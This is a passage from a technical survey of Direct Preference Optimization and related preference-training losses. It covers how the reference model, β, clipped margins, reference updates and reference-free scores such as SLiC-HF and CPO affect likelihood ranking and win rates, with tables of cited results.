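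Chen and colleagues tested how often DPO corrects wrongly ranked pairs by training GPT-2, Pythia 2.8B and Llama 2 7B on HH-RLHF, a dataset of human judgements about helpful and harmless answers. They followed 1,000 training pairs through five epochs. When validation loss was lowest, DPO had corrected fewer than 10 per cent of the pairs that Pythia initially ranked wrongly. Most of the fall in the loss came from widening the gap in pairs that were already ranked correctly. The pairs that were hardest to correct were also substantially longer. These runs all used a single dataset, but publicly released models show similarly low accuracy. On the AlpacaFarm validation set, Zephyr-7B-DPO ranked 42 per cent of pairs correctly by summed log-likelihood and 54 per cent by average log-likelihood.

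The first of those figures is below chance. A likely reason is that chosen responses tend to be longer, which lowers their summed log-likelihood. Chen and colleagues contrast the 42 per cent with an ideal accuracy, computed from the formula for the optimum, of 90 to 100 per cent depending on β. That ideal is demanding because it requires a very large gap for unanimous pairs, even though Chen and colleagues substituted a value of q just below one to avoid the infinite gap the formula gives.

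Meng and colleagues found that, in almost half of the UltraFeedback training pairs that a DPO-trained model ranked correctly by its own score, the chosen response had a lower average log-likelihood than the rejected one. A correct ranking by DPO's score therefore indicated very little about which response was likelier per token. SimPO avoids this discrepancy because it scores responses by their average log-likelihood.

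### Does the likelihood ranking affect generation?

Meng and colleagues object to the mismatch because the trained model generates text without a reference model. They describe generation as approximately guided by average log-likelihood, a common criterion for ranking the candidate continuations kept during beam search decoding. Chen and colleagues likewise consider ranking accuracy more important in practice than reward accuracy, because responses are sampled from πθ and not from the ratio πθ/πref.

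But sampling never involves a choice between the two responses in a training pair. In the second worked pair, the trained policy would produce the rejected response about once in 72 billion samples and the chosen one about once in 320 billion. Making the chosen response the more likely of the two would have no visible effect on its own. The visible effect depends on whether training also changes the probabilities of the many other responses that resemble these two.

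The likelihood of one exact wording is also a poor guide to how often a model gives a kind of answer. If a good answer has a thousand equally likely wordings and a bad one has a single wording that is ten times as likely as any of them, sampling gives the good answer a hundred times as often. Comparing one wording of each would still rank the bad answer first. Averaging over tokens does not remove this problem, and Chen and colleagues point out that nobody knows how to sample from a length-normalised likelihood.

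They also measured how ranking accuracy relates to win rate. During one epoch of DPO training on Pythia 2.8B, they collected responses to 500 training prompts at successive checkpoints and had GPT-4 judge them. Ranking accuracy and win rate rose together at first. As the weights moved further from their starting point, ranking accuracy continued to rise while the win rate fell, even though the test loss was still improving. In a second experiment, they multiplied Δref by a factor between 0 and 2. The two measures moved together more closely when the factor was larger, which supports keeping a reference term even though it makes rankings harder to correct.

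Meng and colleagues found a similar pattern with SimPO, whose reward accuracy is the same as its accuracy at ranking pairs by average log-likelihood. As the target margin γ increased, accuracy on held-out pairs kept improving, but the win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose and then fell. Better likelihood ranking can therefore accompany better responses up to a point and worse ones beyond it, so wrongly ranked pairs after DPO do not on their own show that DPO's score is defective.

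### Clipping the reference margin

A compromise is to remove the reference margin only where it is negative. Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-Based Preference Optimization*, call their version HyPO, for Hybrid-DPO. (It is unrelated to Song and colleagues' HyPO, which adds a KL penalty.) The loss is

loss = −log σ(β(Δθ − max(0, Δref)))

If the reference model already ranks the chosen response higher, the loss is the same as DPO's. If it ranks the rejected response higher, the margin is zero and the policy gap has to become positive. Yuan and colleagues call DPO's behaviour on these pairs "premature satisfaction", because the weight shrinks while the likelihood ranking is still wrong. With Llama 3 8B as the reference model, about 45 per cent of UltraFeedback training pairs had a negative Δref even after SimPO training, and the share was higher for the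 base and SFT versions.

In their most controlled test, DPO and HyPO differed only in the clip. Both started from the same SFT version of Llama 3 8B, trained for one epoch on UltraFeedback, and used the same reference model, learning rate and β of 0.01.

| | DPO | HyPO |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out pairs with Δθ > 0 | 55.9% | 60.4% |
| AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | 24.3% | 28.8% |
| AlpacaEval 2, raw | 21.9% | 28.5% |

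HyPO also won 55.9 per cent of direct comparisons with DPO. Adding an SFT loss on the chosen response to DPO, with a tuned coefficient, raised the length-controlled rate only to 26.1 per cent. The clip adds almost no computation, so a gain of 4.5 points is worth having if it persists over repeated runs.

The reason for the gain is less clear. At β = 0.01, a reference gap of −3 hardly changes the weight, which on the second worked pair would be 0.496 with DPO and 0.504 with HyPO. The clip has a substantial effect only when Δref is tens or hundreds below zero. Yuan and colleagues use summed log-likelihoods, so many of those pairs probably have a much longer chosen response. HyPO may therefore be shifting training weight towards pairs in which the longer response won. The win rates fit this explanation, because the raw rate rose by 6.6 points and the length-controlled rate by only 4.5.

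The main results use a stronger recipe. Yuan and colleagues replaced the SFT reference model with one already trained by SimPO, and subtracted a further constant of 10 from the gap. For each method they reproduced, they searched over two learning rates and two values of β. The length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2 were:

| Starting model | DPO | SimPO | HyPO, full recipe |
|---|---|---|---|
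| Mistral 7B, base | 22.6 | 27.3 | 32.8 |
| Mistral 7B, instruct | 35.1 | 38.4 | 38.9 |
| Llama 3 8B, base | 24.3 | 30.7 | 34.7 |
| Llama 3 8B, instruct | 40.9 | 46.0 | 49.5 |

Yuan and colleagues report an average relative improvement of 41.2 per cent over DPO, but the clip accounts for only part of this. On the Llama 3 base model, it produced 4.5 of the 10.4 points gained, and the new reference model and the extra constant produced the rest. Their ablation doesn't include DPO with the SimPO-trained reference model, so it can't show how much the clip adds to a better reference model. The full method also needs a SimPO run first, so the comparison with SimPO alone is uneven. On Mistral 7B Instruct, the raw win rate rose by 16.5 points over DPO but the length-controlled rate rose by only 3.8, so length may again explain much of the improvement.

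HyPO also scored higher than DPO and SimPO with a 12-billion-parameter Mistral model, with Qwen 2.5 7B and with another preference dataset, HelpSteer2. Its average over six tests of knowledge and reasoning was close to DPO's. On GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, it scored lower than DPO in three of the four main settings. The difference was largest on the Llama 3 base model, where HyPO scored 49.7 per cent and DPO 54.7 per cent.

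Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that the clip can amplify label noise. When a label is wrong and the reference model correctly gives the rejected response a higher probability, DPO's negative margin limits the effect of the error, and HyPO removes that protection. The clipped loss also no longer corresponds to the KL-regularised objective. Suppose raters are evenly split between two responses and the reference gap is 3 in favour of the first. DPO's optimum leaves the policy gap at 3, because there is no preference to learn. Under HyPO, the margin is 3 when the label favours the first response and zero when it favours the second. The expected loss is lowest at a policy gap of 1.5, so training moves the policy away from the reference model even though the raters have no net preference.

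### The score as a reward model

A DPO-trained policy can also score responses written by other models, using the reference log-ratio. Dropping the reference term avoids running a second model, but *RewardBench* (2024) compared ten DPO models with and without the reference model and found clearly lower accuracy without it. The benchmark's chosen responses are about as long as the rejected ones or shorter, so the usual penalty that summed log-likelihood puts on long responses is unlikely to explain the drop.

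*RM-Bench* (2024) tested DPO models trained on four preference datasets. Without the reference model, their accuracies were 54.4, 53.6, 44.6 and 47.8 per cent, against 50 for guessing. With the reference model, they outperformed conventional reward models trained on the same data.

Removing the reference term hurts because Δθ = Δref + (score gap). DPO trains the score gap to match the labels, so ranking by Δθ alone adds back the reference gap, which reflects length and common phrasing as well as quality. These tests therefore show that a model trained with a reference term needs the same term when it is used to rank responses, but not that a score without a reference model is worse when the model has trained on it from the start. On held-out UltraFeedback pairs, Meng and colleagues found that SimPO's score, which uses no reference model, agreed with the labels more often than DPO's.

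Even with its reference term, DPO's score often ranks responses less accurately than a dedicated reward model. On *RMGAP* (2026), a benchmark of varied preferences, a DPO model built on Llama 3.1 8B reached 55.4 per cent pairwise accuracy, while the Skywork-Reward-V2 reward model built on the same base reached 68.0 per cent. The two models had different training data, so the difference can't be attributed to the score alone.

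Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) removed that confound in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* by training DPO-style implicit reward models and explicit ones from the same language models, with the same pairs and the same Bradley-Terry loss. An explicit reward model applies a linear function to the network's internal representation of the prompt and response to compute the reward. In one experiment, prompts asked whether the model agreed with a statement, and the training data had four chosen responses that agreed and four rejected ones that disagreed. Both types of reward model reached perfect accuracy on the original wordings. On paraphrases, the explicit models remained perfect, while the implicit ones fell to about 2 per cent, far below chance.

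An accuracy that low means the implicit reward had reversed. Razin and colleagues trace this to how a training step on one pair affects the rewards of other responses. They assume that the internal representations stay fixed and only the output layer learns. The change in an explicit reward then depends on how similar the responses' representations are, which largely reflects meaning. The change in an implicit reward also depends on whether the tokens match. Raising the probability of one token lowers the probability of others that could have appeared in its place, so training on one way of agreeing can lower the reward for another. They also prove that with one-token responses, an implicit reward model has exactly 50 per cent accuracy on pairs of tokens it never saw in training.

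This mechanism works through changes in log πθ, in which the frozen reference term plays no part, so plain log-likelihood should have the same weakness when used as a score. This weakness also matters for generation, because making a chosen response more likely may not make other responses with the same meaning more likely.

Eight fixed responses are an extreme case. In tests with six models of 1 to 8 billion parameters and UltraFeedback as training data, explicit models were generally more accurate on the ordinary test set and on paraphrased or translated responses. Implicit models did as well or better on the new domains of mathematics and code. The score's weakness therefore seems specific to changes of wording.

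Razin and colleagues also reject the explanation that implicit reward models struggle because they must learn to generate good responses as well as recognise them. They trained Pythia 1B to identify Hamiltonian cycles, routes that visit every point of a graph once and return to the start. The implicit reward model ranked 99.3 per cent of test pairs correctly, compared with 98.0 per cent for the explicit one, yet it never generated a correct cycle. They prove more generally that an implicit reward model can score every correct response at least δ above every incorrect one while the total probability of correct responses grows by a factor of at most e^(δ/β). When δ = β, that limit is about 2.7, so a model that almost never produced a correct response before training may still almost never produce one afterwards.

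## Choosing, weighting and updating the reference model

Developers usually use the SFT model as the reference and often set β to 0.1, but DPO's derivation requires neither. Both choices affect where training on a pair levels off. This happens when the policy's log-probability gap between the chosen and rejected responses reaches Δref + (1/β) × log(q/(1 − q)), where Δref is the same gap under the reference model and q is the share of raters who prefer the chosen response. Replacing the reference model during training therefore moves the levelling-off point as the policy approaches it.

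### How strongly the reference binds

In *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization*, Liu, Liu and Cohan ran an early controlled test of β. They took two 7-billion-parameter SFT models, one built on Mistral 7B and the other, Tulu 2, on Llama 2. They trained each on UltraFeedback for three epochs, with a frozen copy of itself as the reference, and kept the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss from each run. The win rates below are length-controlled scores on AlpacaEval 2, and the ranking accuracies are for held-out pairs.

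| β | Mistral, win rate | Mistral, ranking accuracy | Tulu 2, win rate | Tulu 2, ranking accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT model, no DPO | 7.57 | 43.5% | 8.50 | 43.9% |
| 0.1 | 14.03 | 49.5% | 9.38 | 46.2% |
| 0.05 | 13.29 | 51.3% | 9.96 | 48.3% |
| 0.02 | 16.06 | 54.4% | 10.46 | 53.6% |
| 0.01 | 16.25 | 60.5% | 7.86 | 60.5% |
| 0.005 | 12.36 | 70.4% | degenerate | 68.0% |

The best values of β are five to ten times smaller than the 0.1 that the developers of Zephyr and Tulu 2 used. The gains are modest, given that each score has a sampling error of roughly a point, but lowering β below its best value clearly harms the model. Tulu 2 scored below its own SFT model at β = 0.01 and stopped producing usable text at 0.005. A smaller model, Qwen2 1.5B, also did best at 0.02 and degenerated at 0.001.

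A small β helps because it lets the policy move far enough to overcome a reference gap that favours the rejected response. With q = 0.8, lowering β from 0.1 to 0.01 raises the optimal gap from 13.9 to 139 above Δref. UltraFeedback responses are long enough for Δref to be tens below zero, in which case only the smaller β would make the chosen response more likely than the rejected one at the optimum. On Mistral, ranking accuracy passed 50 per cent only at β = 0.05 or lower. The accuracy of the implicit reward changed far less, staying between 72 and 77 per cent. A smaller β therefore did little to improve how well the implicit reward identified the better response, and mainly made the likelihoods agree with that reward more often.

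The same freedom makes training unstable. DPO's score is a sum over the whole response, so a gap of 139 can come from small changes to hundreds of tokens or extreme changes to a few. Liu, Liu and Cohan measured the average change in log-probability for each token in the vocabulary. Most tokens changed little, but a small group changed a lot, and this group grew as β fell. A change of −10 in log-probability divides a token's probability by about 22,000. Among tokens that appeared at least 100 times, the end-of-sequence token, which stops the response, had the largest drop. Smaller values of β lowered its log-probability further and generally led to longer outputs.

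Ranking accuracy can't be used to choose β, because on Mistral it was highest at β = 0.005, where the win rate was the lowest of any DPO run. A weaker constraint can improve DPO, but a version of the loss without a reference model scored lower in the same study than DPO at its best β.

### Which model serves as the reference

When the reference model is not the starting policy, score gaps no longer start at zero. Suppose the policy starts with a gap of −3 on a pair, as in the second worked example, and a stronger reference model has a gap of +10. At β = 1, the scaled score gap starts at −13 and the pair gets almost the full gradient weight. For q = 0.8, training levels off at a policy gap of 11.4, close to the reference model's gap. This is a form of distillation, because the policy learns to separate the two responses about as widely as the stronger model does. At β = 0.01, the optimal policy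 gap is 149, and the reference model's gap of 10 has little effect on it.

Liu, Liu and Cohan tried two stronger references, Mistral 7B Instruct v0.2 and Llama 3 70B Instruct, which score 20.55 and 34.40 on the benchmark themselves. These are the best win rates over all values of β:

| Model being trained | Own SFT copy as reference | Mistral 7B Instruct as reference | Llama 3 70B Instruct as reference |
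|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, SFT | 16.25 | 20.25 | 15.37 |
| Tulu 2 7B | 10.46 | 7.85 | 11.17 |

The much stronger Llama model was a worse reference for Mistral than Mistral's own SFT copy. With Mistral Instruct as the reference, Tulu 2 scored lower than it had after SFT, and it degenerated whenever β was 0.1 or lower. Liu, Liu and Cohan suggest that a reference has to be similar to the model in training. The two Mistral models share a base model, and Tulu 2 descends from Llama 2. Tulu 2 and Llama 3 tokenize text differently, so similarity evidently doesn't require a shared tokenizer.

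The best β was 1.0 for the two pairings that helped. This fits the distillation account, because a good reference is most useful when the policy stays close to its gaps. Mistral with the Llama reference did best at 0.01, where the reference has little influence. But four pairings are weak evidence for a rule about similarity, and Tulu 2 gained only 0.7 points. Even in the pairing that clearly helped, Mistral scored 20.25, no better than its reference, a model with the same number of parameters that a developer could use instead.

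*sDPO* (2024) attributes the benefit to the reference's earlier preference training rather than its strength. In its preliminary test, DPO on two Mistral-based models worked best when the reference was Intel-7B-DPO, which had already been through preference training, and not SOLAR-0-70B, a much larger and more capable model. But the Intel model is also the same size as the models being trained, so similarity could also explain the result. Liu, Liu and Cohan tested prior training more directly by using their best DPO-trained Mistral as the reference for a fresh run from the SFT model. The second run brought little or no gain. The new model scored 16.75 at β = 1.0, against 16.24 for its reference, and between 14.80 and 15.20 at the four other values of β.

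Larger reference models may be more useful for helping to select the tokens that the loss should cover. *Not All Preferences are What You Need for Post-Training* (2025) recommends them for this purpose in Selective-DPO, and suggests a same-sized model already trained with DPO as an alternative that needs less compute. This advice doesn't contradict the poor results with Llama 3 as a reference for Mistral, because there the reference set a margin on the whole pair rather than picking out informative tokens.

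Most developers only have to choose between checkpoints saved during a single SFT run, and they commonly take the one with the lowest validation loss. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Select Before Use*, report that this rule often fails and that the choice substantially affects the final model. SFT loss measures how well a model imitates example responses, whereas preference training depends on telling good responses from bad ones. For example, one checkpoint might give the chosen and rejected responses log-likelihoods of −24 and −22, and another might give them −26 and −31. The first imitates the chosen response better, but its reference gap (chosen minus rejected) is −2, while the second has a gap of +5.

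Chen and colleagues found the same separation between imitation and ranking in existing models. Reference models rarely ranked pairs accurately on common preference datasets, even though many had probably trained on the preferred responses. According to *Keep the Best, Forget the Rest* (Zhu, Shi and colleagues, 2026), ambiguous pairs can dominate the gradient when the reference model is poorly aligned with human preferences. HyPO, the clipped version of DPO from Yuan and colleagues, changes the loss to handle bad reference gaps, whereas Li and colleagues try to start from a better model.

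RewardRank, a tool from Li and colleagues, estimates how far a checkpoint agrees with the preference objective before any preference training. It requires no training itself, so a developer can compare all the saved checkpoints without a full DPO run for each. The largest gain they report is 67.6 per cent, on the Zephyr recipe. This is a relative increase in the length-controlled win rate over baseline choices, so a baseline of 10 per cent would become 16.8 per cent. The selected checkpoint is both the reference and the starting point for training, so part of the benefit may come from starting with a better model.

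### Over-optimisation on a fixed dataset

During preference training, the loss can keep falling while the model's responses get worse. Researchers call this over-optimisation and usually track it by plotting quality against the KL divergence from the SFT model. *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) describes earlier experiments in which DPO, IPO and SLiC all passed a point beyond which more divergence lowered performance. The decline was often clearer in smaller models. Methods that sample new responses during training also over-optimise, but they achieve better quality at the same divergence.

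Nguyen and colleagues trace the difference to how DPO restrains the policy. While the score gap is small, the DPO loss on a pair is approximately

0.693 − (β/2) × gap + (β²/8) × gap²

On the first worked pair, with β = 0.1 and a gap of 5, this gives 0.474, the same as the exact loss to three decimal places. The linear term pushes the gap wider, and only the squared term limits it. If both responses come from the current policy, the average gradient of the squared term is proportional to the gradient of the KL penalty in RLHF. This condition holds at the start of training on the reference model's own responses, because the policy and the reference are identical. It fails as the policy moves away from the reference, because the responses in the dataset don't change.

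From then on, the constraint acts only through the training pairs. When the responses are drawn independently from one model, half the squared gap between their reference log-ratios averages to the variance of the log-ratio. If the log-likelihoods of all the training responses fall by the same amount, that variance doesn't change. The squared term therefore doesn't penalise the fall, and the lost probability can go to responses that nobody has judged. Nguyen and colleagues go further and identify a part of the gradient that pushes both responses down, more strongly the further the policy has moved. When the log-ratios are all equal, the rest of the gradient cancels this push, so the squared term neither causes nor resists the fall.

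Their remedy is importance sampling, which reweights old data to resemble data from the current policy. Each pair's loss is multiplied by

w = [πθ(y_w|x)/πref(y_w|x)] × [πθ(y_l|x)/πref(y_l|x)]

This ratio compares the policy's probability of writing both responses with the reference model's. On the first worked pair, the log-ratios after training are −1 and −6, so w is e^(−7), or about 0.0009, and the pair has almost no effect on training. Other ratios can become very large, so Nguyen and colleagues cap them. The best cap they tried for summarisation was e, about 2.7.

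IS-DPO was tested by training Llama 3.2 3B to summarise Reddit posts. A fixed reward model supplied the preference labels and judged the results, so a falling win rate could not come from a mismatch between the labels and the judge. At β = 0.01, most alternatives peaked after 30 to 40 per cent of the training data, then declined as their KL divergence from the reference model rose. Adding an SFT loss or a length penalty to DPO did not prevent this. IS-DPO held steady or continued to improve, at a much lower KL. At β = 0.1, it moved further from the reference than the other methods but still scored higher.

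IS-DPO's improvement over DPO was smaller on general dialogue at β = 0.05. On HH-RLHF, GPT-4 preferred IS-DPO's response to the dataset's chosen one in 74.0 per cent of cases, compared with 71.1 per cent for DPO. After training on UltraFeedback, IS-DPO had a raw win rate of 6.33 per cent on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 5.81 per cent for DPO and 6.85 per cent for χPO, another regularised method.

Much of the benefit probably comes from stopping in time. Nguyen and colleagues observed that the average importance ratio falls during training, so fewer and fewer pairs affect the policy, and they compare this to early stopping without a validation set. A developer who has a validation set might get some of the same benefit by stopping DPO when validation performance peaks. The theoretical guarantee assumes that the reference model generated the responses, which isn't true of UltraFeedback.

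### Updating the reference during training

The reference model does not have to stay fixed during training. *Why Alignment Must Precede Distillation* (2025) notes that classical PPO limits how far each update moves the policy from its previous version, while language-model training almost always keeps the original SFT model as the reference. In *Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment* (2025), Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues update the reference during training in DPO, IPO and KTO (which applies a separate loss to each response's log-ratio). They call the DPO version TR-DPO, where TR stands for trust region.

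A hard update copies the policy into the reference every τ steps. A soft update mixes the parameters of the two models after every step:

new πref = α × πθ + (1 − α) × old πref

Setting α = 0 gives ordinary DPO. In both cases training treats the reference as a constant, so no gradient passes through it.

Gorbatovski and colleagues update the reference to restore the curvature of the loss. As the score gap grows, the pair's gradient weight shrinks, and so does the curvature, which depends on σ(1 − σ). This factor falls from 0.25 when the scaled gap is zero to 0.007 when it reaches 5. They hypothesise that if the probabilities of both training responses have started to fall by then, the loss has too little curvature to reverse the fall. A hard update restores the curvature by resetting the gap to zero. On the first worked pair, the unscaled gap returns from 5 to zero, the weight rises from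 0.38 to 0.50, and the reference gap increases from 16 to 21, so further training starts from the separation already achieved.

In a small artificial problem, averaged over 100 random seeds, DPO moved some probability to sequences outside the data. TR-DPO reduced the probability of those sequences and raised the probability of the chosen sequences. This supports the hypothesis, though in a setting far simpler than a language model.

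If each round of training reaches its optimum, updating the reference between rounds has the same effect as lowering β. Each round multiplies the reference probabilities by exp(r/β), up to normalisation, so k rounds at β lead to the same policy as one round at β/k. In the earlier example with three responses, two rounds at β = 1 would raise the best response's probability to 0.80, exactly as one round at β = 0.5 does. Any advantage over a smaller β must therefore come from the path training takes before reaching the optimum.

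Experiments suggest that updating the reference model can improve on DPO with a fixed one. *Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment* compares DPO with TR-DPO, which updates the reference model during training, over a range of β on HH-RLHF with Pythia 2.8B, using automatic ratings of qualities such as coherence and helpfulness. The two methods were rated similarly at low KL from the SFT model. At higher KL, DPO's ratings fell earlier and TR-DPO's reached a higher peak, so lowering β in DPO did not reproduce the gain.

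TR-DPO's results depend heavily on how quickly the reference is updated. With α = 0.6, only 6 per cent of an old reference remains after three updates, so the reference trails the policy by a step or two and almost every pair keeps a weight near one half. This is close to the unweighted gradient, which Rafailov and colleagues found can make a model degenerate. On Reddit summaries, TR-DPO narrowly beat DPO with α = 0.6, but with α = 0.8 it lost 75 per cent of comparisons and won 19 per cent. Hard updates every 64 steps lost 60 per cent and won 30 per cent, while updates every 512 steps beat DPO. Even the recommended settings, α = 0.6 and τ = 512, won more comparisons than they lost in only eight of twelve tests across three sizes of Pythia and two datasets.

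The results with Llama 3 8B look stronger, and they use the faster settings that failed on Reddit summaries:

| Model and test | DPO | TR-DPO, soft, α = 0.8 | TR-DPO, hard, τ = 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base, AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | 18.2 | 27.3 | 27.7 |
| Base, AlpacaEval 2, raw | 15.5 | 23.9 | 25.7 |
| Base, Arena-Hard | 15.9 | 21.3 | 20.2 |
| Instruct, AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | 40.3 | 43.5 | 42.8 |
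| Instruct, AlpacaEval 2, raw | 37.9 | 46.8 | 47.2 |
| Instruct, Arena-Hard | 32.6 | 34.7 | 32.4 |

IPO's length-controlled win rate on the base model rose even more, from 14.4 to 29.5 with soft updates, while KTO's rose by only 0.5 points with soft updates and 2.3 with hard ones. Gorbatovski and colleagues took the baseline scores from Meng and colleagues, whose setup they replicated, instead of retraining those models. Yuan and colleagues' own DPO run on the Llama 3 base model reached 24.3, so the DPO baseline may be low. Against that score, hard updates would gain 3.4 points instead of 9.5. On the instruct model, the raw win rate rose by about 9 points and the length-controlled rate by about 3, so longer responses probably explain some of the raw gain.

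A frozen reference may also do less harm when the SFT model is already good. *Margin Dynamics for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026) argues that a strong starting model moves less during training, so its reference stays up to date. On one 8-billion-parameter model, methods without a reference reached 50.4 to 51.2 per cent preference accuracy on UltraFeedback, against 47 to 48 per cent for those with one. On another with a stronger SFT base, every method scored between 49.0 and 49.6 per cent. These results fit the argument, but accuracies this close to 50 per cent are weak evidence of how well any of these methods learned the preferences.

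### Iterated training and merged references

sDPO updates the reference on a slower schedule. It divides the preference data into parts, trains on one part at a time, and uses each resulting model as the reference for the next. Iterated DPO also collects new data between rounds, with the current policy writing the responses and a judge choosing between them. This keeps the training pairs close to what the policy would now write, but a policy that has learned from bad labels also becomes the next reference.

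Fu and Xue (2026), in *TPMM-DPO*, propose a weighted average of the parameters from all the rounds so far as the next reference. They freeze the earlier models and learn only the weights, by minimising

−log σ(β × (log πmerged(y_w|x) − log πmerged(y_l|x))) − λ × H

H is the entropy of the weights, which is higher when they are more equal. The first term contains no reference model, so it favours a merged model that already gives the chosen response a higher likelihood. In effect, Fu and Xue select the new reference for a large positive Δref. Without the entropy term, the weights tended to concentrate on a single checkpoint and the final win rate was 63.0 per cent, compared with 68.4 per cent at λ = 0.1.

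The experiment used Llama 3.2 3B and HH-RLHF, with some of the labels reversed at random, and ran for three rounds. The table gives win rates against the SFT model's responses, as judged by GPT-4.1-nano. The first round is the same for both methods because both start with the SFT model as the reference.

| Labels reversed | Round 1 | Iterated DPO, round 2 | Iterated DPO, round 3 | Merged reference, round 2 | Merged reference, round 3 |
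|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.2 | 62.0 | 63.9 | 66.1 | 70.8 |
| 10% | 56.8 | 61.5 | 59.7 | 62.9 | 68.4 |
| 30% | 53.0 | 55.4 | 53.2 | 57.4 | 58.9 |
| 50% | 50.6 | 50.1 | 49.0 | 51.3 | 50.1 |

Plain iterated DPO declined in the third round with noisy labels but not with clean ones, which supports Fu and Xue's view that errors build up through the reference. With 10 per cent noise, a simple average of the earlier models removed the decline and reached 63.7 per cent, so the learned weights added another 4.7 points. Noise can't fully explain the gains, because the merged reference also gained 6.9 points in the third round when all labels were clean. Part of the gain may come from a reference that ranks more pairs correctly. The experiments use a single small model, and the reward model that labelled the new pairs also supplied one of the evaluation scores, so they don't yet establish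 how well the method works at larger scales.

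## Log-likelihood without a reference model

A developer can avoid choosing a reference model by removing it from the loss. The score is then the summed log-likelihood, log πθ(y|x), and the score gap equals the policy gap Δθ. This treats every pair as having a reference gap of zero, regardless of how much the two responses' log-likelihoods differ under the SFT model. SLiC-HF and CPO both use this score and add an SFT term.

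Zhao, Joshi and colleagues (2023), in *SLiC-HF*, use a hinge loss:

loss = max(0, δ − Δθ) − λ log πθ(y*|x)

Here y* is a target response, such as an SFT example, and λ sets the weight of the SFT term. Zhao and colleagues set δ to 1. On the first worked pair, Δθ is 16 before training, so the hinge is zero and only the SFT term has any effect. On the second pair, Δθ is −3 and the hinge is 4. The hinge falls to 2.5 when Δθ reaches −1.5, and its slope with respect to Δθ stays constant until Δθ reaches 1.

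Xu, Sharaf and colleagues (2024), in *Contrastive Preference Optimization*, keep DPO's logistic loss and use the chosen response as the SFT target:

loss = −log σ(βΔθ) − log πθ(y_w|x)

The name SLiC-HF now refers to two different losses. The original compares plain log-likelihoods, without a reference model. *Rainbow PO* (Zhao, Winata and colleagues, 2024) instead lists SLiC-HF as a method whose reference is the SFT model. The "hinge" option in TRL, a widely used training library, also keeps the reference model, according to Hugging Face's *DPO Trainer* documentation. Results for these versions are therefore not evidence about the original loss.

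### What the SFT term replaces

Without an SFT term, both losses depend only on the gap, so both likelihoods can fall without raising either loss. The SFT term penalises any fall in the chosen response's likelihood. In the first worked pair, the chosen response's log-likelihood falls from −24 to −25 during training. With β = 0.1, CPO's preference term falls from 0.18 to 0.12, but its SFT term rises from 24 to 25, so the total loss rises. This outcome depends on the scale of the SFT term. If we divided that term by the response's 20 tokens, the total would fall slightly, from 1.38 to 1.37.

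In DPO, the reference model sets a margin for each pair and keeps the policy from drifting. The SFT term serves only the second purpose. Zhao and colleagues describe it as similar to the KL penalty in RLHF but without the extra copy of the SFT weights, and report that earlier work on SLiC found a KL penalty to perform about as well. If y* comes from the SFT data, the starting model already fits it well, so the term mainly resists movement away from that model. CPO's target is the chosen response, which another model may have written, so its SFT term can pull the policy away from the starting model.

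The KL penalty in RLHF applies to any response the policy generates, whereas the SFT term measures only the likelihood of one given response and does not constrain how the policy distributes the remaining probability.

Zhao and colleagues tested SLiC-HF on summarising Reddit posts, using a T5 model with 770 million parameters. A separate ranking model ranked the SFT model's summaries above human-written ones in 45.0 per cent of comparisons. More SFT on the preferred summaries from a human feedback dataset raised this to 51.7 per cent, while SLiC-HF, trained on both the preferred and the rejected summaries from that dataset, reached 82.9 per cent. Most of the gain therefore came from contrasting preferred summaries with rejected ones.

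The SFT term did not prevent drift in length. When Zhao and colleagues trained on the human feedback data, summaries kept getting longer as the loss fell, so they used the ranking model to pick a checkpoint before the summaries became too long. That checkpoint's summaries averaged 41 words, compared with 24 for the SFT model. Training converged when the pairs came from the SFT model's own samples, although the trained model's summaries still averaged about 38 words. Zhao and colleagues suspect that the human feedback data caused the instability because other models had written its summaries.

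### The argument for CPO

Xu and colleagues developed CPO for machine translation. They give two reasons for dropping the reference model. The first is that DPO has to store and run a second model. The second is a theorem that CPO's preference term is an upper bound, up to a constant, on the DPO loss when the reference is πw rather than the SFT model. πw is an ideal policy that exactly matches the distribution of preferred responses. Nobody has access to πw, but it does not appear in the bound.

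The proof assumes that πw gives every chosen response a probability of 1, so the rejected response must have a probability of 0. This makes both the DPO loss and the constant infinite. Once the infinities cancel, the DPO loss is reduced to −βΔθ, and the theorem reduces to −βΔθ < −log σ(βΔθ). This inequality holds for any value of βΔθ, so it gives no particular reason to train on the bound.

A weaker assumption avoids the infinities. For any reference model with Δref ≥ 0 on a pair,

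−log σ(βΔθ − βΔref) − βΔref ≤ −log σ(βΔθ)

The left side is the DPO loss minus a constant, and the right side is CPO's preference term. The bound can be loose. On the first worked pair after training, the left side is −1.13 and the right side is 0.12. On the second pair, where Δref is −3, the inequality fails, with 0.92 on the left and 0.77 on the right. Such pairs are common with real reference models, so the theorem does not show that CPO approximates DPO as people normally use it.

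The experiments are better evidence for CPO, but mostly for its SFT term. Xu and colleagues started from ALMA, a translation model with 13 billion parameters. For each source sentence, they collected three translations, one each from a human, GPT-4 and ALMA. Two automatic quality models, KIWI-XXL and XCOMET, scored all three, and the best and worst became the chosen and rejected responses. The table gives average scores over five language pairs.

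| Training | Into English, KIWI-XXL | Into English, XCOMET | From English, KIWI-XXL | From English, XCOMET |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (ALMA) | 81.50 | 86.74 | 82.66 | 92.76 |
| SFT on chosen responses | 81.99 | 88.40 | 82.42 | 92.54 |
| DPO | 81.36 | 86.58 | 82.07 | 92.25 |
| DPO with SFT term | 82.42 | 89.05 | 84.74 | 93.53 |
| CPO | 82.43 | 89.11 | 85.74 | 94.05 |

Adding the SFT term to DPO closes almost all of the gap with CPO for translation into English. For translation from English, it closes 2.67 of the 3.67 points between DPO and CPO on KIWI-XXL. Dropping the reference model adds the last point, and Xu and colleagues estimate that a difference of about that size agrees with human judgement 75 per cent of the time. They used β = 0.1, the usual value for DPO, so a better-tuned DPO might have done as well.

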